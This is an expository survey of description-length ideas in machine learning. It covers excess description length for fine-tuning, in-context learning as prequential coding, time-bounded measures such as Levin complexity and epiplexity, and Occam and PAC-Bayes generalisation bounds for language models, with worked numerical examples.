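The excess description length is never more than the surplus description length, because the trained model can't do better than the best possible one. Unlike the regret, it leaves out what the model has memorised, because it uses the loss on new examples. With random labels, the excess description length is about zero.

Donoway and colleagues want to tell whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already had. The sender and receiver start with the same pre-trained model, so anything it can already do adds few bits. A low bit count can mean that even someone with few resources could bring out the ability, which matters for safety evaluations.

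### A worked case with a hundred concepts

One of their examples is a task with K separate concepts. Each training example involves one concept, chosen at random. The model learns a concept completely the first time it occurs, which lowers the loss on all later examples of that concept by Δ bits.

After n examples, the expected fraction of concepts the model hasn't seen is about e^(−n/K). Leaving out the loss that remains once a concept is known, which cancels in the subtraction, the expected quantities are

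prequential code length ≈ KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K))

n × L_test ≈ nΔe^(−n/K)

The first formula counts Δ bits for each concept the model has met so far. The second applies the final model to n new examples, and it still pays Δ bits whenever an unseen concept comes up. The excess description length is the difference. With 100 concepts and Δ = 3 bits, the formulas give:

| Training examples | Prequential code length, bits | n × L_test, bits | Excess description length, bits | Excess per example, bits |
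|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.5 | 27.1 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 189.6 | 110.4 | 79.3 | 0.79 |
| 179 | 249.9 | 89.7 | 160.3 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 298.0 | 10.1 | 287.9 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 300.0 | 0.1 | 299.9 | 0.30 |

After ten examples, the model has learned roughly ten concepts but still fails on nine out of ten new examples, so the subtraction removes almost the whole code. The total eventually levels off at 300 bits, three for each concept. The excess per example is highest at about 1.79 examples per concept, or 179 examples here. At that point the model has not seen about 17 of the 100 concepts, although Donoway and colleagues place the peak near full coverage. Seeing all 100 takes about 520 examples on average.

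The researchers regard a rise in the excess per example as a sign of teaching, and a steady fall as a sign that the model already had the ability. They also summarise a companion study of arithmetic and reasoning in models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In those experiments, first teaching a model a related skill reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

A slow learning rate makes the prequential code longer, so comparisons of excess description length need the same training method. If a model has to learn an answer format as well as the task, the early results can mostly reflect learning the format, so Donoway and colleagues suggest counting only the answer's tokens. Like the regret, the excess description length is not the length of a message from which someone could rebuild the model.

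Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measure the size of complete programs that adapt a known model to a task. They look for the shortest program that reaches a chosen score, without counting the original model or standard software libraries. Some of their programs contain compressed training data. These programs decompress each batch with the current model and then train the model on it, which is a prequential code in practice. Others contain a small set of extra weights or a compressed prompt.

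On mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 KB were enough for strong results on some tasks. The length needed depended heavily on which version of the model the receiver had. Reaching the best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes with versions that had only been pretrained, and far less with versions that developers had already trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. These lengths are upper bounds, so shorter programs may achieve the same results.

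### In-context learning as a prequential code

A language model can also adapt to new data without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains several examples of a task, the model often does better on the next one. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) describes this in-context learning as prequential coding inside a fixed model.

In an ordinary prequential code, both sides retrain the network after each block. Here, the network only reads the earlier examples. Its fixed weights act as the learning method, and its temporary activations act as the model it has learned so far. The losses on successive examples add up to a prequential code length for the whole dataset.

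Suppose a network trains on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different bias, and all biases are equally likely. Predicting with Laplace's rule gives the lowest possible loss. After seeing seven heads in ten tosses, a network that has learned this rule and whose weights are now fixed gives heads a probability of 8/12. Its losses on the 1,000 tosses with 700 heads add up to the same 886 bits as before.

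More generally, training a network to predict the next item in many different datasets minimises their average prequential code length. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that in-context learning is a predictable result of such training. Elmoznino and colleagues also connect in-context learning to a preference for simple explanations, because minimising code length favours simple models that fit the data.

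The code length is conditional on the network, however. A complete description of a dataset D also has to include the learning method T:

K(D) ≤ (prequential code length of D using T) + K(T)

Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training on many datasets keeps the network from memorising any one of them. The network's description can still be long, however. As with the 500 MB compressor, the weights become a small part of the total only if enough datasets share them.

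To test the theory, they trained transformers on many small artificial datasets, some from linear or wave-shaped functions and others from the code-breaking game Mastermind. One version of the network learned to predict the next, unseen example. Another learned to reproduce the answer to an example already in the prompt, with a restriction that kept it from looking the answer up. With few examples, the first version predicted new data better, especially on harder tasks. With many examples, the two did equally well. On noisy data from simple curves, the second version fitted needlessly complicated curves to 15 points.

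The networks also predicted better from few examples than networks trained from scratch on each dataset. The in-context learners had already trained on many datasets of the same kind, so this isn't an equal comparison of total description lengths. With more data, the networks trained from scratch caught up, and on Mastermind they did better. A single pass through a fixed network limits the computation available for learning, whereas ordinary training can continue for as long as necessary.

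A standard transformer was the only architecture that did well on Mastermind, but others beat it on sequences designed to resemble language. GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, did worse on Mastermind than the small specialised networks, and even worse than simply predicting from how often each answer had occurred so far. That result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a low average code length in training doesn't guarantee a short code for an unfamiliar task.

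Information in the prompt can also replace information in the weights. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) proves that a longer context never increases the minimum information about a task that the weights must hold to reach a given error rate. A predictor can always ignore the added text, so it never needs to store more, and it may need to store less.

They then trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on the same amount of text from books, varying the context length. Accuracy on questions without supporting documents rose as the context length increased to about 2,000 tokens, then fell. This fits their explanation that models store less when the context contains the information. A network that compresses long documents well can therefore do worse when the receiver has only the weights and a short question.

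## Should computing time be charged as well?

A code length in bits is the same whether the receiver can decode the file in a second or has to train a network for months. The prequential code uses this to leave the weights out of the message and have the receiver compute them.

Finzi and colleagues use standard estimates of the computation needed for decoding. Running a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 2ND arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight and token. Training it takes about 6ND, because working out how to adjust the weights takes another four operations per weight and token. Decoding therefore takes about 2ND operations with a two-part code and about 6ND with a prequential code.

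The table compares the two codes for a network with 70 billion weights and a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The assumed losses are the same as in the earlier example, 2.8 bits per token on average during training and 2.6 at the end.

| | Two-part code | Prequential code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB | none |
| Encoded text | 455 GB | 490 GB |
| Total | 595 GB | 490 GB |
| Operations to decode | 2.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |

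The prequential code saves 105 GB and takes 3.9 × 10²³ more operations, or about 470 billion per bit saved. On a single processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, decoding would take about 47 years instead of 16.

The gap is much wider for a receiver who has neither the weights nor the corpus and wants only one new gigabyte of text. At four bytes per token, running the finished network on that text takes about a day on the same processor, but training the network first still takes 47 years.

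### Why Kolmogorov complexity ignores time

Kolmogorov complexity leaves out running time partly because time depends more on the reference machine than length does. Switching machines adds at most a constant to the length but can multiply the running time. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), even an efficient universal machine may be slower than the machine it simulates by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the running time.

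If computing time isn't counted, the shortest description may be useless in practice. Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*, asks what good a short program is if it takes "the life of the universe" to produce its output.

It also means that computation can't create information. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) states the classical rule that an output's complexity is at most the input's complexity plus the program's, up to a constant.

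AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that the training algorithm is a short program, yet the resulting networks have tens of millions of weights. Since the rules, the training program and a random seed are enough to reproduce those weights, their Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores computing time, is tiny. Raising the number of practice games from a thousand to ten million adds only four digits to the program, although the two networks would play very differently.

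An even shorter program could play perfectly using minimax, which works backwards from every possible end of the game and assumes that both players always choose their best move. It needs no learned weights, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. For someone with unlimited computing power, the best chess strategy therefore contains almost no information.

This is the right measure for someone who wants to store AlphaZero in very little space and doesn't mind repeating the training. But it is a poor measure of what the trained network contains, because it gives almost the same value for a strong player and a beginner.

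### Adding time to the program length

The logician Leonid Levin proposed counting both length and time. Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), defines a complexity that amounts to

Kt(x) = the smallest possible value of [program length + log₂(running time)]

over all programs that output x. Each doubling of the running time counts as one more bit.

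The logarithm comes from the time it takes to find a program by blind search. Suppose a computer runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of length L a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of its time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about t × 2ᴸ steps in total, and the logarithm of that is L + log₂ t. A 30-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program that runs for about a million both have a value of 40, so the search finds either one after about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, steps.

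Levin showed that searching in this order is as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor, for problems whose answers are easy to check. Fortnow adds that the constant is usually so large that the result is only a theoretical oddity.

Taking the logarithm makes the charge for training very small. The prequential decoder's 5.9 × 10²³ operations add 79 bits, or about ten bytes. The two-part decoder performs a third as many operations, which lowers its total by only 1.6 bits, while it adds 105 GB in length. The total for AlphaZero's weights also stays almost as small as before.

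Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar idea to prediction. Solomonoff's classical prior, which nobody can compute exactly, favours strings with short programs. The speed prior also favours strings that a program can produce quickly. It rests on the postulate, stated in *The New AI*, that the total probability of all strings that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. Doubling t halves this limit, which adds one bit to the minimum code length for such strings, as in Levin's measure.

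If we know a fairly fast program that fits the data, the speed prior makes it very unlikely that a much slower one produced them, as *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* explains.

The speed prior is computable but slow to compute. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) analyse a variant that can predict data from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the data's length. Computing the variant can take doubly exponential time. They also prove that Schmidhuber's original version predicts deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time, but leave open how well it predicts random ones.

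### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues set a fixed time limit instead of adding computing time to the code length. They take the two-part code from MDL and allow only programs that finish within T steps. Each program P must be a complete probability model that can, within the limit, compute the probability of any given string and draw random samples.

For data X from some distribution, let P* be the allowed program that minimises

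length of P + expected value of −log₂ P(X)

If several programs tie, P* is the shortest of them. The two parts of its total are then

epiplexity: S_T(X) = length of P*

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = expected value of −log₂ P*(X)

Epiplexity measures the structure that a model can usefully extract within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. For a million fair coin tosses, the best program gives every sequence the same probability, so the epiplexity is a few bits and the entropy is a million bits. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both are close to zero.

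Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities with neural networks, using requential or prequential coding to measure the model's length. Their time limit includes the 6ND operations of training and the operations needed to run the network on the data.

The paper discusses AlphaZero only as an illustration, but the definition suggests that if X were a large collection of AlphaZero's moves, the epiplexity would depend on T. If T is long enough to repeat the training, P* can be the rules, the training program and a seed, so the epiplexity is small. If T is shorter, P* has to contain the weights or some other ready-made description of how AlphaZero plays, and the epiplexity can be megabytes.

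### Strings that only look random

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell from a truly random one. Suppose the seed has k bits and the output n bits, and let ε be the largest advantage that any such test has over guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial time limits,

H(output) > n − 2 − nε

S(output) ≤ c + nε

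where c is a constant. For a good generator ε is negligible, so almost the whole string counts as random and almost none of it as structure.

To see why, suppose a fast model could often encode the generator's outputs in 20 bits fewer than n. As with random labels, at most about one in a million truly random strings can have such a short code. Checking the code length would then be a fast way to distinguish the outputs from random strings, and by definition no such test exists. A model that treats all strings as equally likely already has a total of n bits plus a constant. The entropy takes up nearly all of this, so the program must be short.

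If a generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. A time limit alone doesn't change this, because a sender who knows the seed can transmit it and the receiver can quickly run the generator. Epiplexity gives a different answer because the same model has to work for every possible seed, so it can't contain the right one. With unlimited time, a model could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and the apparent randomness would fall from a million bits to about 256.

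The theorem assumes, as modern cryptography does, that such generators exist. It also describes what happens as seeds and strings get longer, so it doesn't give an exact time limit at which a particular string stops looking random.

### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules.

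Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They measured the information in 100 million tokens of final rows, given the starting rows.

| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Apparent randomness | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Simple and periodic | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Doesn't improve | Highest | Almost none |
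| 54 | Complex, with moving patterns that collide | Improves slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps, the row is the original shifted by 48 places, which a network can learn easily. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing useful. Under rule 54, the networks could learn some of the moving patterns and what happens when these patterns meet.

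The programs that generated the three datasets differ only in an eight-bit rule number. Someone who knows the rule and the starting row can compute the final row exactly, so the final row contains no randomness in Shannon's sense.

However, the experiment doesn't measure epiplexity as defined. A short program can apply any of these rules 48 times to 64 cells with 3,072 table look-ups, far less work than running a transformer. This is well within the time limit, so by the formal definition all three datasets should have very little structure or randomness. The measured differences show what transformers could learn when they had to predict the final row directly. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that using one type of network is a source of error, but expect the error to be minor in most cases.

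A second experiment with rule 54 tests the effect of the time limit more directly by changing only the amount of computation. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows, one for every four steps. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to simulate the rule itself, which has a shorter description than a list of patterns and collisions.

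They expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure. In one test, they trained transformers on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but working out the moves from the position is hard. Games with the position first had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, although the difference vanished at small computing budgets. Kolmogorov complexity would be almost the same for both orders, since a short program can convert one into the other.

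Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, not whether it is useful for a particular task. *Compositional Objectives* proves that, under an approximation to epiplexity that takes little compute, two representations of the same data can get identical scores even though one allows perfect classification and the other does no better than chance.

### Choosing the exchange rate

The main objection to charging for time is that there is no natural way to convert seconds into bits. Levin adds the logarithm of the running time, but Eric Allender's version, which Fortnow also describes, adds the whole running time, one bit per step. Allender requires only that the program can produce any single requested bit of x in that time. To produce the last bits of the 1.4-trillion-token corpus, a prequential decoder would still have to go through almost the entire training. If each operation counts as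 one step, this would add 5.9 × 10²³ bits, about 13 billion times the length of the uncompressed text. The prequential code is much shorter than the plain text under Levin's measure but would be far longer under Allender's.

Levin's logarithm is clearly justified if the aim is to find programs by blind search. It doesn't fit the costs of someone who rents processors, because doubling the running time roughly doubles the bill.

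A fixed limit on computing avoids converting seconds into bits, and compression contests often set one. In the example, a limit of 3 × 10²³ operations rules out the prequential code, so the two-part code wins with 595 GB. A limit of 10²⁴ allows both, and the prequential code wins with 490 GB. The limit is still a choice, but anyone who disagrees with it can see the number and substitute another, whereas Levin's measure builds the choice into its formula.

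But a fixed limit treats all programs within it as equally good, whether they take a second or a year, and excludes any that run slightly over. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that the limit has to be set in advance, whereas Levin's measure weighs length and time together. Anyone setting a limit also has to decide which computation counts towards it. Finzi and colleagues count both training and running the model, because a limit on running alone would allow models that took unlimited computation to find. They don't count the sender's other work, such as trying out different settings.

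Researchers can report the shortest total description for a range of time limits instead of choosing one. This total never increases as the limit gets longer, because every program that was fast enough before is still allowed. But epiplexity can rise or fall, as it did with rule 54, so an epiplexity figure means little without its time limit.

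## Does a short description mean the model will generalise?

A model's code length also limits how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. This limit doesn't depend on computing time. The argument only requires that there are few short descriptions, so it holds even if decoding one would take years.

A model's training risk is its average loss on its training data, and its true risk is its expected loss on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. If a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its risk is its error rate.

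### Few models have short descriptions

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of all images. The chance that it gets all of 1,000 random images right is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 600 million. If someone picked the classifier before seeing the images, a perfect score would be strong evidence that its error rate is below 2%.

But training picks the classifier from many candidates after seeing the images. With a million candidates that are each wrong 2% of the time, the chance that any of them gets a perfect score is still at most 0.17%. With a trillion, luck alone would produce more than a thousand perfect scores on average.

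The number of candidates depends on the code length, because at most 2ᴸ models can have descriptions of L bits or fewer. A million models fit into 20 bits and a trillion into 40. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the standard proof, which covers all code lengths at once, in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. The proof uses a prefix-free code, in which no description is the beginning of another. The bit sequences that start with a given L-bit description make up a share 2⁻ᴸ of all possible sequences, much as each string in arithmetic coding takes up part of the interval from 0 to 1. These shares can't overlap, so they add up to at most 1.

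Let δ be the probability of being misled that we are willing to accept, such as 5%. The proof gives each model with an L-bit description a share δ × 2⁻ᴸ of it. A model with true error rate p gets n independent examples right with a probability of at most e⁻ⁿᵖ. Setting this equal to the model's share and solving for p gives a limit for models without training errors:

true risk ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n

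For models with some training errors, Hoeffding's inequality takes the place of that probability. It limits the chance that the training risk is more than ε below the true risk to e^(−2nε²). The same steps then lead to the Occam bound:

true risk ≤ training risk + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all models in the code simultaneously, including whichever one the training produces. For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and 95% confidence, the formula gives these limits:

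| Description length | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 32 million bits (a million weights at 32 bits each) | 14.9 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 14.9 on the gap is what researchers call vacuous. Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten labels is wrong 90% of the time, so the formula is already useless there once the model's description exceeds about 117,000 bits, or 2.3 bits per training image.

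Researchers have to fix the code before they look at the training data. Otherwise, they could exploit the decompressor loophole again by giving the finished network a one-bit codeword and claiming an excellent bound.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the argument from single models to probability distributions over models. In place of L, they use the KL divergence from the distribution after training to a prior fixed in advance. This divergence is also the length of the weights in Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weights code. If the distribution after training contains only one model, and the prior gave that model probability 2⁻ᴸ, the divergence is L bits.

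The agreed code can include an entire pre-trained model, as long as the model doesn't depend on the examples in the bound. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* applies this to judges, language models that decide whether another model's output is safe. For one judge with 8 billion weights, the smallest adaptor takes 80 bits: 64 for its values and 16 for a scale they share. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, adaptors of this kind had guaranteed error rates of 17% to 23%. Standard adaptors took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and their bounds were vacuous, although their error rates on test data were 2 to 7 percentage points lower. If a judge's developers had already trained it on some of the examples, the guarantee would no longer hold.

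### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) that ordinary image networks can fit random labels with 100% training accuracy. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so with ten labels its generalisation gap is about 90 percentage points.

Older theories of generalisation based their bounds on everything a network's architecture could fit. They therefore gave the same bound to a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels, and that bound is vacuous for an architecture that can fit anything. The Occam bound can differ between the two networks because L is the description length of one particular trained network.

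Random labels seem highly compressible if the weights aren't counted. When a network has memorised random labels for the CIFAR-10 images, its log loss is close to zero, so the labels take almost no bits instead of 166,000, just as real labels would.

But anyone with the images and the network can read off the labels, so a description of the network is also a description of the labels. By the counting argument, random labels almost never have a description much shorter than the plain list. The network must therefore take up about 166,000 bits in any code. At that length the Occam bound allows a gap of 1.07, so it correctly gives no guarantee for a network that can't predict new random labels better than chance.

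When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels with the variational code, the weights took no bits. The same network could memorise the labels with ordinary training, but the variational code also counts the bits needed to describe the weights, so memorising the labels would not have shortened the total description.

### Bounds for language models

The Occam bound doesn't apply directly to language models. It needs independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on each other. It also needs a loss with an upper limit, and the log loss has none, since a model can give the actual next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

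In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated whole documents as the examples. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. Each of the V tokens in the vocabulary then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α) bits. With 50,000 tokens and α = 1%, the limit is about 22 bits. The square root in the Occam bound has to be multiplied by the range of the loss.

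This bound allows very few bits per weight. Suppose there are 10 million documents and the loss has a range of 20 bits. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 bits per token then requires a model description of no more than about 1.8 million bits. For a model with 100 million weights, that is less than a fiftieth of a bit per weight.

Lotfi and colleagues achieved such short descriptions by restricting how the weights could change from the start of training. Each weight matrix could change only by the product of two thin matrices, and the numbers in those could move only within a random subspace. This produced the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, meaning bounds that guarantee better predictions than guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. The largest models had more than 800 million weights. However, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize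 Better With Scale* that compressing models this much severely harms their performance.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token as an example. The method compares the loss on each actual token with the expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text. If the 10 million documents have 1,000 tokens each, the model can now take up 1.8 billion bits, or 18 bits per weight, for the same gap.

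The guarantee is narrower, though. It covers new continuations of the texts in the training data, not new documents.

Finzi and colleagues kept the token-level approach but used a sharper inequality and quantised weights. Their bound depends on C, the model's description length per training token, measured in nats. For N weights at b bits each and D training tokens,

C ≈ (N/D) × b × ln 2

gap ≤ C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss from quantisation

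The first term, C times the loss of uniform guessing (ln V), is usually the largest. Σ measures how much the losses on individual tokens vary around their expected values, and √(2C) comes from mixing in the uniform guesses. The earlier token-level bound was proportional to √C times the range of the loss. Since C is well below 1 for these models, having C rather than √C in the largest term makes the bound much smaller.

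At 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the compute-optimal ratio, C is 0.035 times the number of bits per weight. The following table assumes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, Σ = 0.1 (roughly the value Finzi and colleagues give), and no harm from quantisation.

| Bits per weight | C | C ln V | √(2C) | Σ√C | Largest possible gap, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 2.1 |
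| 1 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

Finzi and colleagues put a typical training loss at around 2 nats per token. The loss on new tokens would be guaranteed to be at most about 4.1 nats at four bits per weight, and about 2.7 at one bit. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats, so neither bound is vacuous, but the four-bit bound is about twice the training loss. Their own example, with three bits per weight and a quantisation loss of 0.1, gives a gap of 1.8 nats.

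The requential code describes a model in about one bit per weight, a length few quantisation methods could reach without ruining the model. In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues used this code length in the same bound, for models with up to a billion weights trained on web text. With compute-optimal training, the resulting guarantees were better than those from an idealised four-bit code that loses no accuracy.

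Their largest model of English text split into single characters had 247 million weights and a guaranteed gap of 0.26 nats per character. By the formula, four bits per weight would give a gap of about 1.2 nats. If Σ is again about 0.1, a gap of 0.26 nats corresponds to a little under half a bit per weight.

The bound is still much larger than the actual gap. Finzi and colleagues point out that when a language model trains for only one or a few passes over its data, its loss on new text is almost the same as on its training text. The bound explains why the gap is small, since a model this compressible could have a large gap only by a very unlikely accident.

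### Several passes through the same text

Qiu and colleagues also tested how the bound changes when a model trains on the same 100 million tokens many times. The bound was best at about one pass and then got steadily worse, because the terms containing C grew faster than the training loss fell.

If the finished weights are coded at four bits each, the model takes up the same space after ten passes over the text as after one, so its bound falls with the training loss. The requential code gets longer with repeated passes because the teacher learns details of the repeated text and passes them on to the student.

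This matches the usual course of overfitting, but a rising upper bound doesn't prove that the true loss is rising. The requential code also never gets shorter, even when the student forgets something, so part of the increase may come from information the final model no longer retains. The best number of passes in practice could therefore be higher than the number that minimises the bound.

### Regret and the generalisation gap

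The requential code requires a special training run with a teacher. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* instead uses the regret, which needs no teacher. The paper presents a theorem that the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, which would give the subtraction method a stronger justification.

The theorem measures the description length in an unusual code, based on how often each set of weights would come up if training were repeated many times on the same images, with the labels drawn again from the true distribution each time. Common weights get short codes and rare ones get long codes. If the training itself is random, the theorem subtracts the random bits that the receiver could recover by the bits-back argument.

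The theorem depends on one assumption:

probability of the training labels under the trained network ≥ probability of those labels given only the images and the final weights

The left side is the network's own predictions, and the right side is what an ideal observer could infer about the labels from the exact weights and knowledge of how the training works. The assumption is plausible if the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits, or if the weights nearly identify the labels.

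The theorem depends entirely on this assumption, because by Bayes' rule its inequality for a single training run is equivalent to the assumption. The paper acknowledges that nobody can check the assumption directly for real networks. There is also reason to doubt it, because with a fixed random seed and 32-bit weights, changing even one label would probably change some of the weights slightly. The observer could then identify the labels with near certainty, and the assumption would hold only for a network with practically no training loss.

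The paper then derives a bound on the test error, but this bound is always vacuous. It applies to a fixed pool of examples divided at random into a training set and a test set, and the code has to encode the division as well as the weights. For 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the division alone takes about 39,000 bits. If a model is wrong on exactly 10,000 of the images, the probability that all its errors fall in the test set is about 2⁻³⁹⁰⁰⁰. The bound excludes only outcomes whose probability is below a threshold set by the code length, and encoding the division lowers that threshold enough to allow this outcome. The bound therefore permits 100% test error even if the regret is zero.

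The experiments are more informative. They cover 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels. The networks differed in depth, batch size and the strength of two methods for reducing overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether the gap was measured in log loss or error rate. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. On CIFAR-100, the correlations for regret were also above 0.9. Three small networks there had negative regret, though a description length can't be negative. Strong weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%.

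We should expect much of this correlation from the definitions. The regret and the generalisation gap in log loss both subtract the final training loss from losses on images the network hadn't trained on. The regret divided by the number of images is roughly an average of such gaps, with the predictions made by networks at earlier stages of training. The regret can therefore be a useful indicator of overfitting even if it doesn't measure the length of the weights.

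### Long codes and compressed models

A bound applies only to the model that the code describes. Lotfi and colleagues' guarantees cover models they trained in a restricted way, Finzi and colleagues' cover quantised models with some uniform guessing mixed in, and Qiu and colleagues' cover the student model. These guarantees carry over to the original model only to the extent that it makes the same predictions.

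A long code is no evidence that a model generalises badly. The Occam bound allows a gap of up to 54 for the CIFAR-10 network whose weights take 428 million bits, yet the network gets 92.9% of new images right. It may have a short description that nobody has found, and no general method can prove that it doesn't.

For most practical purposes, a separate test set gives a better guarantee with less work. If the model is fixed before anyone uses the test images, there is only one candidate, so L is zero. With 10,000 test images, we can then say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, for a model of any size. Bounds based on description length are mainly useful for explaining why a model generalises, or when labelled data are too scarce to set some aside.

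### When every model is wrong

A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's error on training data and its error on new data, whichever model someone chooses. Minimum description length (MDL) also selects the model, by taking the one with the shortest total description, and it can select a poor model if none of the available ones is correct.

Suppose two models, neither of them correct, answer a yes-or-no question. The first is wrong 1% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.999999, so each mistake takes about 20 bits to encode and the average is 0.199 bits per answer. The second is wrong 3% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.97, so it averages 0.194 bits. If their descriptions are equally long, MDL picks the second model, which makes three times as many errors, because the first is far too confident. With more data, the difference in total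 code length grows.

Letting the code adjust each model's confidence would fix this example, but it doesn't work in general. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification Under Misspecification* (2007), Grünwald and Langford constructed a classification problem in which MDL fails even with this adjustment. Some data points are noisier than others, but every model assumes the same amount of noise throughout. However much data MDL receives, it keeps selecting classifiers that are clearly worse than the best one available.

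This is consistent with the Occam bound. If the selected descriptions became short compared with the number of examples, the gap would shrink to zero and MDL would find the best classifier. In the constructed problem, MDL keeps selecting longer descriptions as the data grow, because each one saves more bits on the training labels than it adds. Minimising the Occam bound would avoid the failure, since its square root penalises long descriptions more heavily than MDL does when there are many examples.

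### Shortcuts and shifted data

All these guarantees assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. The bounds for safety judges, for example, apply to the outputs of one model with a fixed system prompt and the same mix of user requests. Any change to these requires a new calculation.

A preference for short descriptions can hurt generalisation when the source of the data changes. Yang and colleagues give the example of strings with some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of these two may be shorter than the general rule and fits the training data equally well, but it rejects every longer string that follows the rule.

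Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict when a network will abandon such a shortcut. The calculation resembles the break-even point for large compressors:

number of examples at the switch = extra description length ÷ bits saved per example

If the intended rule takes 2,500 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves a quarter of a bit per label, the switch from the shortcut to the intended rule should come at 10,000 examples.

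The researchers tested this on handwritten digits by training networks to decide whether a digit was below or above 5. The digits also had colours that partly matched the answer, and every image had a small watermark that could predict the answer well but came in many patterns. Colour was the easiest clue to learn and the watermarks were the hardest. They estimated how long a description each clue required by scrambling the other clues, training a network on the resulting images and calculating its regret.

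The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to the shape of the digit when they had more. In separate tests where watermarks were the most predictive clue, they used shape first and later switched to the watermarks. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts sudden switches, but the real networks switched gradually and used both clues for a time.

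More data can therefore make a model either more or less reliable when conditions change. It helps if the intended rule predicts better than the shortcut, but it can hurt if a more complex clue predicts even better and holds only in the training data. In both cases, the network's loss on data from the original source falls.

Yang and colleagues study a similar problem in language models that solve a task step by step. An ordinary model sees everything it has written so far. A recursive model opens a separate context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary model can imitate a recursive one with a description longer by at most a constant factor plus a constant. The two therefore have similar guarantees on data like the training data.

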